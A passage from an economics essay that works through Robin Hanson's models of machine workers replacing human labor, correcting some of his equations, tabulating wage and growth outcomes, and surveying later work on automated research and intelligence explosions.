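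Fornaro, an economist at CREI in Barcelona, thinks the slump is a real possibility but that policy can prevent it. Workers spend a large part of their income, so AI that shifts income away from them may depress demand. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but AI worsens the trade-off between inflation and employment, and rates may reach zero before demand recovers.

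Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, make a formal argument similar to Ford's. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same task for $30, so the firm saves $70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's product, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 of those sales. Each firm therefore automates more than the firms would if they decided together, and twice as much when there are very many firms. This excess automation lowers the firms' profits as well as hurting workers.

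The result depends on money leaving the industry. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's product. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits on it, the problem shrinks, and in this example it disappears once owners spend half, the same fraction as workers. The $30 paid for AI also leaves the industry, although in a whole economy it would be somebody's income.

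More importantly for Ford's claim, production never falls in the basic model. Each task yields one unit of output whether a person or a machine does it, so the lost demand lowers prices and profits but not the quantity of goods produced. The model gives a reason to expect too much automation, but not an economy that cannot sell what it makes.

The objection returned in February 2026, when Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents replace much white-collar work by 2028 and wipe out consumer spending. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly blamed the scenario for that week's fall in the stock market. Citadel Securities replied that such fears ignored basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, 2026).

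Interest rates can help tell the two views apart. They rise in Hanson's model, because investors compete for funds to build machines, but fall if Ford is right, because nobody wants to expand. Investment has been strong so far. The economist Neil Dutta calculated that AI-related investment added more to American growth in the first part of 2025 than consumer spending did, and warned that data centers could make it harder to build housing (Fortune, 2025). Hanson's model would predict this kind of competition for resources. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics also expects the AI investment boom to raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates an economy nor slows it. It adds that the boom may be narrower than the totals suggest, and that the workers who gain from AI may not spend enough to replace what displaced workers no longer spend.

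## Replacing workers one job at a time

In Hanson's first model, machines become profitable in every human job at the same moment. In practice, computers have taken over jobs gradually, one type after another, and the second model allows for this.

### A range of jobs

The model numbers job types from 0 to 1 and writes the number as θ, so a quarter of all jobs lie below θ = 0.25. Either people or computers can do any job, but people have an advantage a(θ) that differs between jobs. If a(θ) is 3, one person does as much of that job as three units of computer. Hanson arranges the jobs so that the advantage rises with θ. The work done in a job is

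$$f(\theta) = a(\theta)\,h(\theta) + m(\theta)$$

where h and m are the amounts of human and computer labor in the job. Within a single job the two simply add up, so they are perfect substitutes. Total output multiplies all the jobs together, which in logarithms becomes a sum:

$$\ln Y = \ln A + \beta \ln K + \rho \int_0^1 \ln f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

The exponent ρ covers all jobs combined. Hanson gives no value for it, so the calculations below use 0.27, the sum of the first model's shares for human labor (0.25) and ordinary computers (0.02). This model doesn't need the first model's separate category for ordinary computers, because whether a computer is "ordinary" or "intelligent" depends only on the job it does.

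One computer can therefore replace some people and help others. Suppose new machines double the work done in 1 percent of jobs. Total output rises by about 0.19 percent, and so does the value of an extra hour of work in each of the other jobs. In the jobs with the new machines, the value of an extra human hour falls by almost half, because there is now twice as much of that work. (Later models often assume that jobs complement each other more strongly than this.)

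### The border job

An employer compares the cost of getting the same amount of work from computers and from people. A unit of computer labor rents for R = P(I − ln′P). The same work from people costs w/a(θ), the wage divided by their advantage at that job. If the wage is $50,000 and the rental cost is $20,000, computers are cheaper only where the human advantage is below 2.5. Since the advantage rises with θ, the two cost the same at exactly one job, the border job b. Computers do every job below b, and people do every job above it.

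Each job carries the same weight in output, so employers spend the same amount on each. All computers cost the same, so they spread evenly over the jobs from 0 to b, with M/b in each. People likewise spread evenly over the rest, with H/(1 − b) in each. At the border, equal spending at equal cost must produce equal amounts of work, so M/b = a(b)H/(1 − b), or

$$\frac{M}{H} = a(b)\,\frac{b}{1-b}$$

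If computers do a quarter of the jobs and people are twice as productive as computers at the border, there are two thirds of a unit of computer labor for each person. If computers do three quarters of the jobs and people are six times as productive at the border, there are 18 units for each person.

Nobody becomes unemployed in this model. People who lose the border job move up into the remaining human jobs, where they add to the supply of labor. Everyone is equally skilled and earns the same wage, even in jobs where people's advantage over computers is enormous.

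### Two ways to calculate the wage

The wage is labor's marginal product, which depends on output per person and on how many jobs people still do. It also has to match the cost of a computer at the border:

$$w = \rho\,(1-b)\,\frac{Y}{H} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w = a(b)\,P\,(I - \ln' P)$$

In growth rates, with a constant interest rate, these become

$$\ln' w = \ln'\!\left(\frac{Y}{H}\right) + \ln'(1-b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln' w = \ln' a(b) + \ln' P$$

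In the first equation, wages rise as long as output per person grows faster than the range of human jobs shrinks. If output per person grows by 2.8 percent a year, as it does before the switch in the first model, computers can take over up to 2.8 percent of the remaining human jobs each year without lowering the wage. When computers take over jobs slowly, wages rise almost as fast as output per person, as workers are used to.

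The second equation describes the same balance from the computer side. Hardware halves in price every two years, so wages hold steady only if people's advantage at the border doubles every two years. Wages peak when the border reaches jobs where that advantage grows more slowly, then fall.

The long-run outcome depends on how large people's advantage over computers is in the jobs they do best. If people are never more than 20 times as productive as a unit of computer in any job, the wage can never exceed 20 times the unit's rental cost, and it must eventually fall nearly as fast as the price of hardware. The border approaches 1 without reaching it, so people keep working but crowd into fewer and fewer kinds of job.

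Wages can keep rising if the advantage has no upper limit and increases quickly enough near the top. With Hanson's sample values, growth approaches 45 percent a year as computers take over nearly all jobs. For wages to keep up, people's advantage at the border must rise by at least 74 percent each time the range of human jobs halves. This threshold follows from the two wage equations, though Hanson does not state it. People's share of output would still shrink toward zero, because it is proportional to 1 − b.

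Korinek and Suh reach a similar split in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where tasks differ in the computing power they require. Wages may rise forever if task complexity has no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, but if complexity has a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. They give the human brain's finite computing power as one reason to expect a limit. Uploads would make that argument concrete, since a computer that could run a copy of a person could do any mental job with a finite amount of computing power. Restrepo also writes the work done in a job as human labor plus computing power divided by the amount needed to replace one unit of labor in that job, which is almost exactly Hanson's f(θ). He assumes that this amount eventually becomes finite for every job.

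### From a quarter of jobs to three quarters

Setting the two wage equations equal shows how fast the border has to move:

$$\ln' a(b) - \ln'(1-b) = \ln'\!\left(\frac{Y}{H}\right) - \ln' P$$

The right-hand side is large because hardware prices fall quickly, so something on the left-hand side has to change quickly too. Either computers move into jobs where people have a much greater advantage over computers, or the range of human jobs shrinks fast.

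In Hanson's example, people's advantage is three times as great at b = 0.75 as at b = 0.25, hardware prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year. As the border moves from b = 0.25 to b = 0.75, the logarithm of the advantage rises by log 3, or 1.10. The range of human jobs shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25, also a factor of three, which adds another 1.10. On the right-hand side, output growth contributes 0.22 a year and falling hardware prices contribute 0.347, for a total of 0.567. The change therefore takes 2.20/0.567, or 3.9 years, which Hanson rounds to four.

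The paper does not give the change in wages over those four years, but it can be calculated from the equations. Output per person rises by about 135 percent while the share of jobs that people do falls by two thirds, so the wage falls by about 22 percent. Computer labor per person rises 27-fold, as in the earlier example, where it rose from two thirds of a unit to 18. If the 22 percent growth rate is compounded yearly rather than continuously, the change takes 4.0 years and wages fall by about 26 percent.

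Wages fall by 22 percent in this model, much less than in the first model, where four years of steady growth at a constant interest rate cut them by three quarters. Workers move into jobs where they have a greater advantage over machines, which offsets most of the effect of falling hardware prices on wages. This protection lasts only while their advantage keeps rising.

### An error in the growth equation

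Hanson's printed growth equation for this model, numbered (5), contains a term that should not be there. Writing α = ρ(1 − b) for the share of human labor and γ = ρb for the share of computers, it reads

$$(1-\beta-\gamma)\,g = \ln' A + \alpha \ln' H - \gamma \ln' P - \alpha \ln'\alpha - (\alpha+\gamma)\ln' a$$

To check it, start from the production function with the computers and people in place:

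$$\ln Y = \ln A + \beta \ln K + \rho\left[\,b \ln\frac{M}{b} + \int_b^1 \ln a(\theta)\,d\theta + (1-b)\ln\frac{H}{1-b}\right]$$

A small move of the border changes the bracket by ln(M/b) − ln a(b) − ln(H/(1 − b)) for each unit of b. That is zero, because people and computers produce equal amounts at the border job. Output growth therefore comes only from technology and the inputs:

$$g = \ln' A + \beta \ln' K + \gamma \ln' M + \alpha \ln' H$$

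With a constant interest rate, K grows at the rate g, as before. Employers spend γY on computers, and γ now grows along with b, so ln′M = g − ln′P + ln′b. Substituting both, and writing b′ for the yearly movement of the border, gives

$$(1-\beta-\gamma)\,g = \ln' A + \alpha \ln' H - \gamma \ln' P + \rho\, b'$$

The last term is the same as Hanson's −α ln′α. The term in ln′a drops out because people's advantage in any given job stays the same over time and only the border moves.

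The mistake matters for the four-year example. Halfway through, at b = 0.5, the border moves by about 0.13 a year. With the first model's values for the other parameters, the corrected equation gives growth of about 26 percent, or 24 percent per person, close to the 22 percent Hanson assumed. The printed equation gives about 5 percent, which would contradict the example.

After the correction, the ρb′ term raises growth while the border is moving and disappears as computers approach the last jobs, so growth ends up at the same 45 percent. Two conclusions that Hanson drew from the extra term therefore do not hold. He argued that growth is slower early on, when the advantage at the border is rising fastest, and that gradual automation could make the final difference in growth rates even larger than in the first model.

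### If the interest rate rises on the way

All of this assumes a constant interest rate, which is hard to defend when growth is speeding up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses the standard growth model, in which rates rise with growth and start to move before the technology exists, as soon as households begin to expect it.

As in the first model, a rising rate supports wages for a while. It also slows growth, because investors hold less general capital for each unit of output, and this effect is large. Suppose the interest rate halfway through the change is 30 percent and rises by a tenth of itself each year, so that it reaches 33 percent a year later. Growth at that point would drop from about 27 percent to about 7. (The calculation lets people's advantage rise by a constant percentage from job to job, which is why it starts from 27 percent and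 not 26.)

The four-year estimate depends mostly on how fast hardware gets cheaper, so it is less sensitive to output growth than the wage estimate is. If output per person grew by only 2.8 percent a year, and the rental cost still halved every two years, the border would take 5.9 years instead of four to move from 0.25 to 0.75, and wages would fall by 61 percent instead of 22. A rising interest rate would lengthen the change further and reduce the fall in wages.

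Bond yields have not yet risen as expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading AI companies released major models. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have expected consumption to grow more slowly. They may also have expected AI to enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets, which would lower yields even if growth sped up. These changes are far smaller than the rise of about 40 percentage points that the first model implies under logarithmic utility.

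### Hardware, software and education

Hanson's third model takes education and software out of general capital and assigns both to particular jobs. A person needs education to do a job, and a computer needs software. With e for education, s for software and σ for their importance in a job, the work done is

$$f = h^{1-\sigma}(\nu e)^{\sigma} + m^{1-\sigma}s^{\sigma}$$

Both σ and ν are higher in jobs further up the range. Hanson argues that ν is greater than one because people start with more general knowledge than computers do, so a unit of education achieves more than a unit of software.

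The formula above swaps the paper's printed exponents, which put σ on labor and hardware. Hanson describes σ as the weight of education and software and uses it that way in his formulas for the product shares, so the printed exponents are probably a mistake.

This model again has a single border job, and the growth equation keeps its form, including the mistaken term, which now has a larger coefficient. Growth after the change depends on the combined share of raw labor and hardware. That share stays constant as computers take over jobs, because hardware's share rises by as much as raw labor's falls. If the combined share is 0.27, as in the first model, growth is again eventually 45 percent.

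The third model adds an order in which people lose their jobs. Computers first take the jobs that need little education or software. For example, if σ equals θ, the lowest job needs only raw labor and the highest needs only education. In that case, when computers do half of all jobs, they do three quarters of the work that raw labor used to do. People are left with jobs in which most of their pay is a return on education.

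The exponents also affect wages. In the version above, the wage equals the rental cost multiplied by ν raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), with ν and σ taken at the border job. If education makes people twice as effective there as software makes computers, the wage is twice the rental cost when σ is 0.5 and 16 times when σ is 0.8. Cheap hardware would hardly help computers compete in a job that depended almost entirely on education or software. If σ reached 1 at the top of the range, wages could therefore keep rising even if education never made people more than twice as effective as software makes computers. With the exponents as printed, the wage is ν times the rental cost, and it falls with hardware prices whenever ν has a limit. Hanson's statement that the earlier wage results carry over directly is therefore safer for the printed version than for the one the paper describes.

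That protection depends on software staying expensive in every job and for every machine, but software is easy to copy. *GATE* (2025), a more detailed model of AI automation, treats training an AI system as a one-time cost, after which any number of machines can run it. Training mainly determines which tasks computers can do, while the computing power available to run the system determines how many digital workers there are. Hanson suggests representing cheaper software as a gradual decline in people's advantage. Taken literally, this would make people less productive instead of making computers more productive, so general technology would have to rise to compensate.

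### The sea and the plateau

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article explains the second model without equations. It describes jobs as a landscape seen from the side, where the height of the ground shows how much better people are than machines at each job. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the high ground. Machines do the jobs that are under water, and the border job is at the shoreline. The sea rises as machines get cheaper or smarter. Moravec's *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998) had already compared the growth of computing power to a flood.

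If machines are much better suited to some jobs than others, a small fall in their cost replaces workers in only a few jobs. If they are about equally suited to many jobs, the same fall can replace workers in all of them. Hanson expects the second case if the cheapest intelligent machines are simulations of human brains, because their abilities relative to people would be about the same in most jobs.

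The second model can quantify the slope. The table uses the corrected growth equation with Hanson's sample values, a constant interest rate, and an advantage that rises by the same percentage from each job to the next. In each row, the border moves from b = 0.25 to b = 0.75. The first row differs slightly from Hanson's example because growth is calculated rather than assumed.

| Human advantage at b = 0.75 compared with b = 0.25 | Time taken | Output per person | Wage |
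|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as great | 3.6 years | 2.6 times as high | down 15% |
| 10 times as great | 6.1 years | 3.6 times as high | up 22% |
| 100 times as great | 10.8 years | 7.2 times as high | up 141% |

When jobs differ little in how well they protect workers from being replaced by computers, the change is faster and worse for workers, since the jobs they move to are only slightly safer than the ones they lost. If jobs differ more, wages can more than double while computers take over half of all jobs.

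The article gives three reasons growth would speed up once machines take over the plateau of jobs. The first is that factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which Hanson thinks could double or quadruple growth by itself. The effect is somewhat smaller in the first model, where growth would rise from 4.3 percent to about 7.4 percent if investors could build machine workers but only ordinary computers kept getting cheaper. The second reason is that the cost of making workers would then fall as fast as the cost of computing. The third is that computers improve faster when people use more of them, an effect missing from the models that assume hardware prices fall at a fixed rate.

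The magazine's opening predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called this a bit too bold and quoted the last draft, which said only that a change might come and might be as dramatic as those two.

Seven years later, Hanson (2015) argued against expecting a plateau soon in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*. Martin Ford had warned in *Rise of the Robots* that computers could displace many workers at once if many jobs needed about the same computing power. Hanson replied that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had stayed fairly steady. This suggests that jobs vary greatly in the computing power they require and are spread fairly evenly across that range.

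In the second model, suppose computers took over 1 percent of all jobs each year, while hardware prices halved every two years and wages did not fall. Computers would need 50 years to take over half of all jobs, and prices would halve 25 times in that period. People's advantage over computers would therefore have to be at least 33 million times larger in the last of those jobs than in the first. Hanson's four-year example uses a factor of three. The example assumes a very different distribution of people's advantage across jobs from the one Hanson later inferred from history, but the two views are compatible because the plateau of 2008 comes from brain simulations, while the even spread of 2015 describes ordinary software.

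The best recent evidence on how machine ability varies across tasks comes from language models. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. About 60 percent of the answers were usable without edits. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need for the task. Newer models improved on short and long tasks alike, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task.

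Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is progressing like a rising tide, over several years, and is unlikely to overtake people suddenly across large groups of tasks. This finding may still support a plateau in Hanson's terms, because over fairly level ground one would expect the tide to lift performance on thousands of tasks by similar amounts and bring nearly all of them to a high success rate by about the same year. Hanson's "rapid" transition also takes about four years. However, the study measures whether an answer is acceptable, not what it costs compared with a person's work, and it leaves out purely physical jobs, where the ground may be much steeper.

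## How returns to scale and learning change the growth rate

With the baseline shares, all three of Hanson's models end at growth of about 45 percent a year. That rate depends mostly on the denominator of the growth equation, which after the switch to machine workers equals the fixed-factor share, 1 − α − β − γ. The baseline share is 0.23, so doubling every other input raises output by 71 percent. When the share is smaller, each round of reinvestment adds more and growth is faster.

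### Small changes in the shares

Hanson tries one alternative, raising all the product shares by 20 percent, to α = 0.30, β = 0.60 and γ = 0.024. General technology then has to improve by only about 0.34 percent a year, instead of 1 percent, to keep growth before the switch at its familiar rate. The doubling time after the switch falls from 18 months to less than six months.

Nearly all of the change in the growth rate comes from the fixed-factor share, which falls by two thirds, from 0.23 to 0.076. The numerator of the growth equation rises by only 12 percent.

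The table adds three cases that are not in the paper. They keep α + γ at 0.27 and technology growth at 1 percent, and raise general capital's share by the amount the fixed factor's share falls. The last column again uses logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 5 percent.

| Case | Fixed-factor share | Growth rate | Doubling time | Output consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.23 | 45% | 18 months | 30% |
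| More general capital | 0.10 | 104% | 8 months | 14% |
| Hanson's variant, all shares 20% higher | 0.076 | 152% | 5.5 months | 10% |
| More general capital | 0.05 | 207% | 4 months | 7% |
| No fixed factor | 0 | no steady rate | – | – |

The added cases would also have made past growth faster, at 5.9 percent with a share of 0.10 and 6.9 percent with a share of 0.05. Correcting this by slowing the progress of general technology lengthens the doubling times only a little, to 8.5 and 4.3 months respectively.

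With no fixed factor, doubling the inputs doubles output. Better technology and cheaper hardware add further gains, so the return on capital keeps rising. An interest rate that started at 50 percent would reach about 56 percent a year later, and growth would rise with it.

The model does not include construction delays, which matter most in the faster cases. At a growth rate of 207 percent, the economy would grow eightfold in the year it took to build a factory, so delays would probably keep growth well below that rate.

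### Is 0.23 conservative?

In *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc (2024) estimate that about 3 percent of world income went to natural resources in 2019, counting fuels and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population doubled in that time.

Their list leaves out urban land, which also earns income. *Measuring Factor Income Shares at the Sector Level* reports sizeable land shares in American services as well as in agriculture. But urban land would have to earn about a fifth of all income to bring the total to 23 percent, which seems far too much when capital as a whole earns only about a third in Trammell and Korinek's figures. On present evidence, 0.23 is conservative, probably by a wide margin.

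The choice of land share matters even more if hardware stops getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek study this case with a land share of 5 percent. The economy's growth rate is then the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05, so if technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. With Hanson's 0.23, the same calculation gives 4.3 percent, no faster than the model economy grew before the switch.

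The resource share is small today but could still become large. The Cobb-Douglas function keeps it constant by assumption. Eden and Kuruc also use a more general function, in which the share rises if other inputs multiply and cannot easily replace resources. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and it is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. If it were 0.5, the resource share would rise from 3 to 23 percent once the other inputs had grown about tenfold relative to resources, which would take four or five years at baseline growth rates.

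The historical record is closer to Cobb-Douglas. Since 1970, labor and capital have grown much faster than the use of farmland, timber, fresh water or fossil fuels, and the resource share has stayed flat. But Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity are often well below 1 over short periods and rise over longer ones, as people find substitutes. An economy that doubled every 18 months would need those substitutes much sooner. So 0.23 looks cautious at the switch to machine workers, but less clearly cautious a few years later.

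### Learning by doing

In his one endogenous variation, Hanson lets technology improve with experience:

$$A \propto \left[\int_{-\infty}^{t} Y\,ds\right]^{\varphi}, \qquad P \propto \left[\int_{-\infty}^{t} M\,ds\right]^{-\psi}$$

General technology improves as total past output grows, and computer hardware gets cheaper as the total amount of computing capital ever used grows. Hanson sets the exponents for these two effects, φ and ψ, at 0.23 and 0.89 to reproduce the baseline rates before the switch. Each doubling of total past output then improves technology by about 17 percent, and each doubling of the total computing capital ever used cuts hardware prices by 46 percent.

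If output grows steadily at the rate g, total past output also grows at g, so ln′A = φg. Experience with computers grows as fast as the quantity of computers, so

$$-\ln' P = \psi \ln' M$$

The paper mistakenly prints ln′Y instead of ln′M in this step, since computers multiply much faster than output. Because ln′M = g − ln′P, the correct version gives −ln′P = ψg/(1 − ψ). With growth of 4.3 percent, hardware prices then fall by about 35 percent a year, as they should. Under the printed version, they would fall by 3.8 percent a year and take 18 years to halve.

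Hanson's final formula is nevertheless correct:

$$g = \frac{\tilde\alpha \ln' H}{1-\beta-\varphi-\tilde\gamma/(1-\psi)}$$

Population growth is now the only source of growth that the model takes as given. It hardly mattered in the baseline, but here growth would stop if the population stopped growing. Eden and Kuruc expect world population to peak later this century.

The denominator starts at 0.087. Moving 0.001 of the product from people to machines lowers it by 0.009, because the hardware share is divided by 1 − ψ, or about 0.11. Hanson lowers the human share from 0.25 to 0.241, so machines do 3.6 percent of the work that people did. This cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, whereas in the main model it falls only to 14 years. At a human share of 0.24, the denominator is negative, so the economy has no steady growth rate and growth keeps speeding up.

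Results this close to zero depend on rounding. The unrounded values of φ and ψ, 0.2321 and 0.8894, give Hanson's 13 months, but the rounded values printed in the paper give almost 15. The table also shows results with ψ one hundredth higher and one hundredth lower.

| φ and ψ | Doubling time, human share 0.25 | Human share 0.241 | Human share 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2321 and 0.8894 | 16.1 years | 13 months | growth keeps speeding up |
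| 0.23 and 0.89 | 16.3 years | 14.6 months | growth keeps speeding up |
| 0.23 and 0.88 | 19.1 years | 5.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.23 and 0.90 | 12.9 years | growth keeps speeding up | growth keeps speeding up |

Nobody can measure a learning rate accurately enough to choose between these rows. The variation is also hard to reconcile with history, because computers have been taking over work for decades and Trammell and Korinek find no sign that growth is rising. In setting his values, Hanson attributes the whole fall in hardware prices to experience, which probably makes the feedback too strong.

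### When research runs away

Learning by doing improves technology as a side effect of production. In most recent growth models technology comes from research, which somebody has to pay for. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a short version of such a model:

$$Y = A K^{\beta}, \qquad \ln' A \propto A^{-\varphi} I_A^{\lambda}$$

K now includes machine workers and all other capital, and I_A is investment in research. The exponent λ describes how much faster technology improves when research investment rises. The exponent φ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so a high φ slows growth. Hanson's φ is a different parameter, and a high value of it speeds growth.

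Suppose technology improves at a steady rate. More research then has to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas exactly, so φ ln′A = λ ln′I_A. If research investment and capital both grow as fast as output, the production function becomes

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\varphi}\,g + \beta g$$

When λ/φ + β is greater than one, the right-hand side is larger than the left at any positive growth rate. Growth produces more than enough investment to sustain itself, so it speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of 0.32 for λ/φ, taken from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy. At that value, growth accelerates if β is above 0.68.

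Hanson's economy passes this test. Growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ is greater than the fixed-factor share. After the switch, the shares of everything that investors can build add up to 0.77, which leaves a fixed-factor share of 0.23, and λ/φ is 0.32. The steady 45 percent growth rate therefore depends on technology following a path set outside the model. If research responds to investment as Bloom's estimate suggests, the diminishing returns that Hanson assumes are too weak to guarantee a steady rate.

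*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls λ/φ the return to research and defines it as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eden and Kuruc report a range of 0.2 to 0.5 from Bloom's work and say the return could be closer to one. With a return of 0.2, Hanson's economy would narrowly fail the test, but if hardware prices kept halving every two years, its steady growth rate would still be above 300 percent. With a fixed-factor share of 0.05, it would pass at any value in that range.

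The condition for accelerating growth is harder to meet if machines do only the research and people are still needed for production. Trammell and Korinek show that the return to research must then exceed one. Estimates for the whole economy are too low, but some for particular fields are high enough, including about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for AI software. Both of these estimates may include benefits from discoveries made in other fields.

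Some historical evidence supports this feedback. In its report on explosive growth, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argues that growth sped up for thousands of years because more output supported more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, richer families in the leading economies had fewer children, which broke the loop. Machine workers would restore it, because investors could turn output into more workers. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the ancient data are poor and that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution might also explain them.

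In the equations, runaway growth can make output infinite in a finite time, which is impossible in reality. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, treats such a result as a sign that the economy will reach conditions the model was not built for. On this reading, passing the test means that growth accelerates until something outside the equations stops it. The test doesn't show how fast growth would be by then.

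### Minds smarter than any human

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that Hanson does not try in his paper to model an agent smarter than any existing human, or ask whether such an agent could invent still smarter ones. This is a fair description, because each machine worker in the models does one person's job, and the number of workers grows without any of them becoming smarter.

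Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with a nuclear pile, whose reaction depends on k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. The first pile had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For AI, the counterpart of k is how much further improvement each improvement in thinking makes possible. If returns are poor, millions of machines as clever as John von Neumann might achieve only slightly more than one would. If returns are good, an AI could improve its own software without waiting for new factories. Yudkowsky attributes an intermediate view to Hanson, in which k is slightly above one and growth speeds up across the whole economy.

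One way to represent smarter machines in Hanson's equations is to assume they do more work with the same hardware, which has the same effect as making machine workers cheaper. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computation needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved each year. If the hardware needed for one person's work also halved each year, on top of the fall in hardware prices, growth after the switch would be 120 percent a year and output would double in about seven months.

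AI systems might also raise the return to research. Human research grows by adding separate people who communicate slowly, while a larger AI system could consider more ideas at once. A laboratory could run many copies of its best researcher. The average ability of human researchers has fallen as research has expanded. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of 3/5 for the return to research without that decline, compared with about 1/3 with it.

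Neither change covers a machine that can solve problems no number of people could solve, because the equation L = H + U measures all labor in human equivalents. If such machines are possible, Hanson's figures may be too low, but we cannot calculate by how much from these equations.

### What could slow research down

The condition for runaway growth already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken far more research labor. It adds that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work or be unable to divide it up.

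The second problem may be worse than the standard equation implies. With a constant λ, doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion however many researchers there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design changes, install them, test them and try again. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more of them work at once.

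The outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still accelerates indefinitely, only later. If they improve more slowly still, automated research may raise the growth rate without causing this acceleration. The last case resembles Hanson's main model, with technology improving at a steady but possibly higher rate. If general technology improved by 5 percent a year instead of 1, growth after the switch would be 62 percent.

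The need for experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that research needs equipment and physical work as well as thought, so adding only AI thinking helps less and less. It estimates that 100 times the research effort in a year would produce about as much as speeding up research 30 times. It still expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and estimates that fitting a century into ten years would require research effort to grow by around 90 percent a year. In Hanson's baseline, the number of machine workers more than doubles every year, which would be enough if a constant fraction of them did research. Laboratories and equipment might not keep up, because general capital grows only as fast as output.

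People may also remain necessary for some research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI. Better AI increases effective computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the long run, the slower of these two effects determines how much research capacity grows. If the human share shrinks too slowly, running more AI researchers on the same chips does not make progress accelerate.

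Firms might also choose to do less ambitious research. Trammell and Korinek explain that very rapid innovation can remove the reason to pay for it, because an inventor profits only until somebody else invents something better. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models firms that combine existing ideas, some closely related and some far apart. Automation speeds up the growth of knowledge until competition pushes firms towards combining closer ideas, after which further automation slows that growth. This result comes from a numerical simulation, so it shows that a slowdown is possible but not at what level of automation it would begin.

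Other recent work finds the feedback strong enough to overcome such obstacles. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to runaway growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks quickly enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a probability of about 50 percent that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for greater chip production.

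These estimates rely on returns to research measured while research effort was growing fairly slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that its own measure is exact only under steady growth and may not hold if AI begins to improve itself quickly. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks its timing depends on how well AI systems can do research in parallel, which hardly anyone has studied. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when the additional agents begin to repeat each other's work.

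## Under what conditions wages fall

In Hanson's first model, wages start to fall when investors build machine workers, which are perfect substitutes for people. Perfect substitution alone does not lower wages, because an economy can fill up with machine workers without wages falling if their price stays the same and no other input is scarce. Wages fall if machine workers get cheaper relative to the equipment that workers use, or if their growing numbers leave less of a fixed input, such as land, for each worker.

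### When new technology must raise wages

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, give a general argument that technology helps workers. They compare economies that have fully adjusted to different levels of technology, assuming constant returns to scale, competitive markets and an interest rate that technology does not change. Under these assumptions, better technology raises the average real wage as long as investment goods, such as machines and buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show their relative price falling.

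The proof is short for an economy with one product and one kind of worker. Write output as F(L, K, θ), where θ is the level of technology, and let r be the interest rate and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. (Caselli and Manning also include materials, which drop out in the same way as capital.) With constant returns, payments to workers and owners of capital use up all of output, so workers receive what is left after the owners' share:

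$$wL = F(L,K,\theta) - (r+\delta)K$$

Better technology produces more from the same inputs, and it may also lead investors to add capital. Total wages change by

$$L\,\frac{dw}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial K} - (r+\delta)\right]\frac{dK}{d\theta}$$

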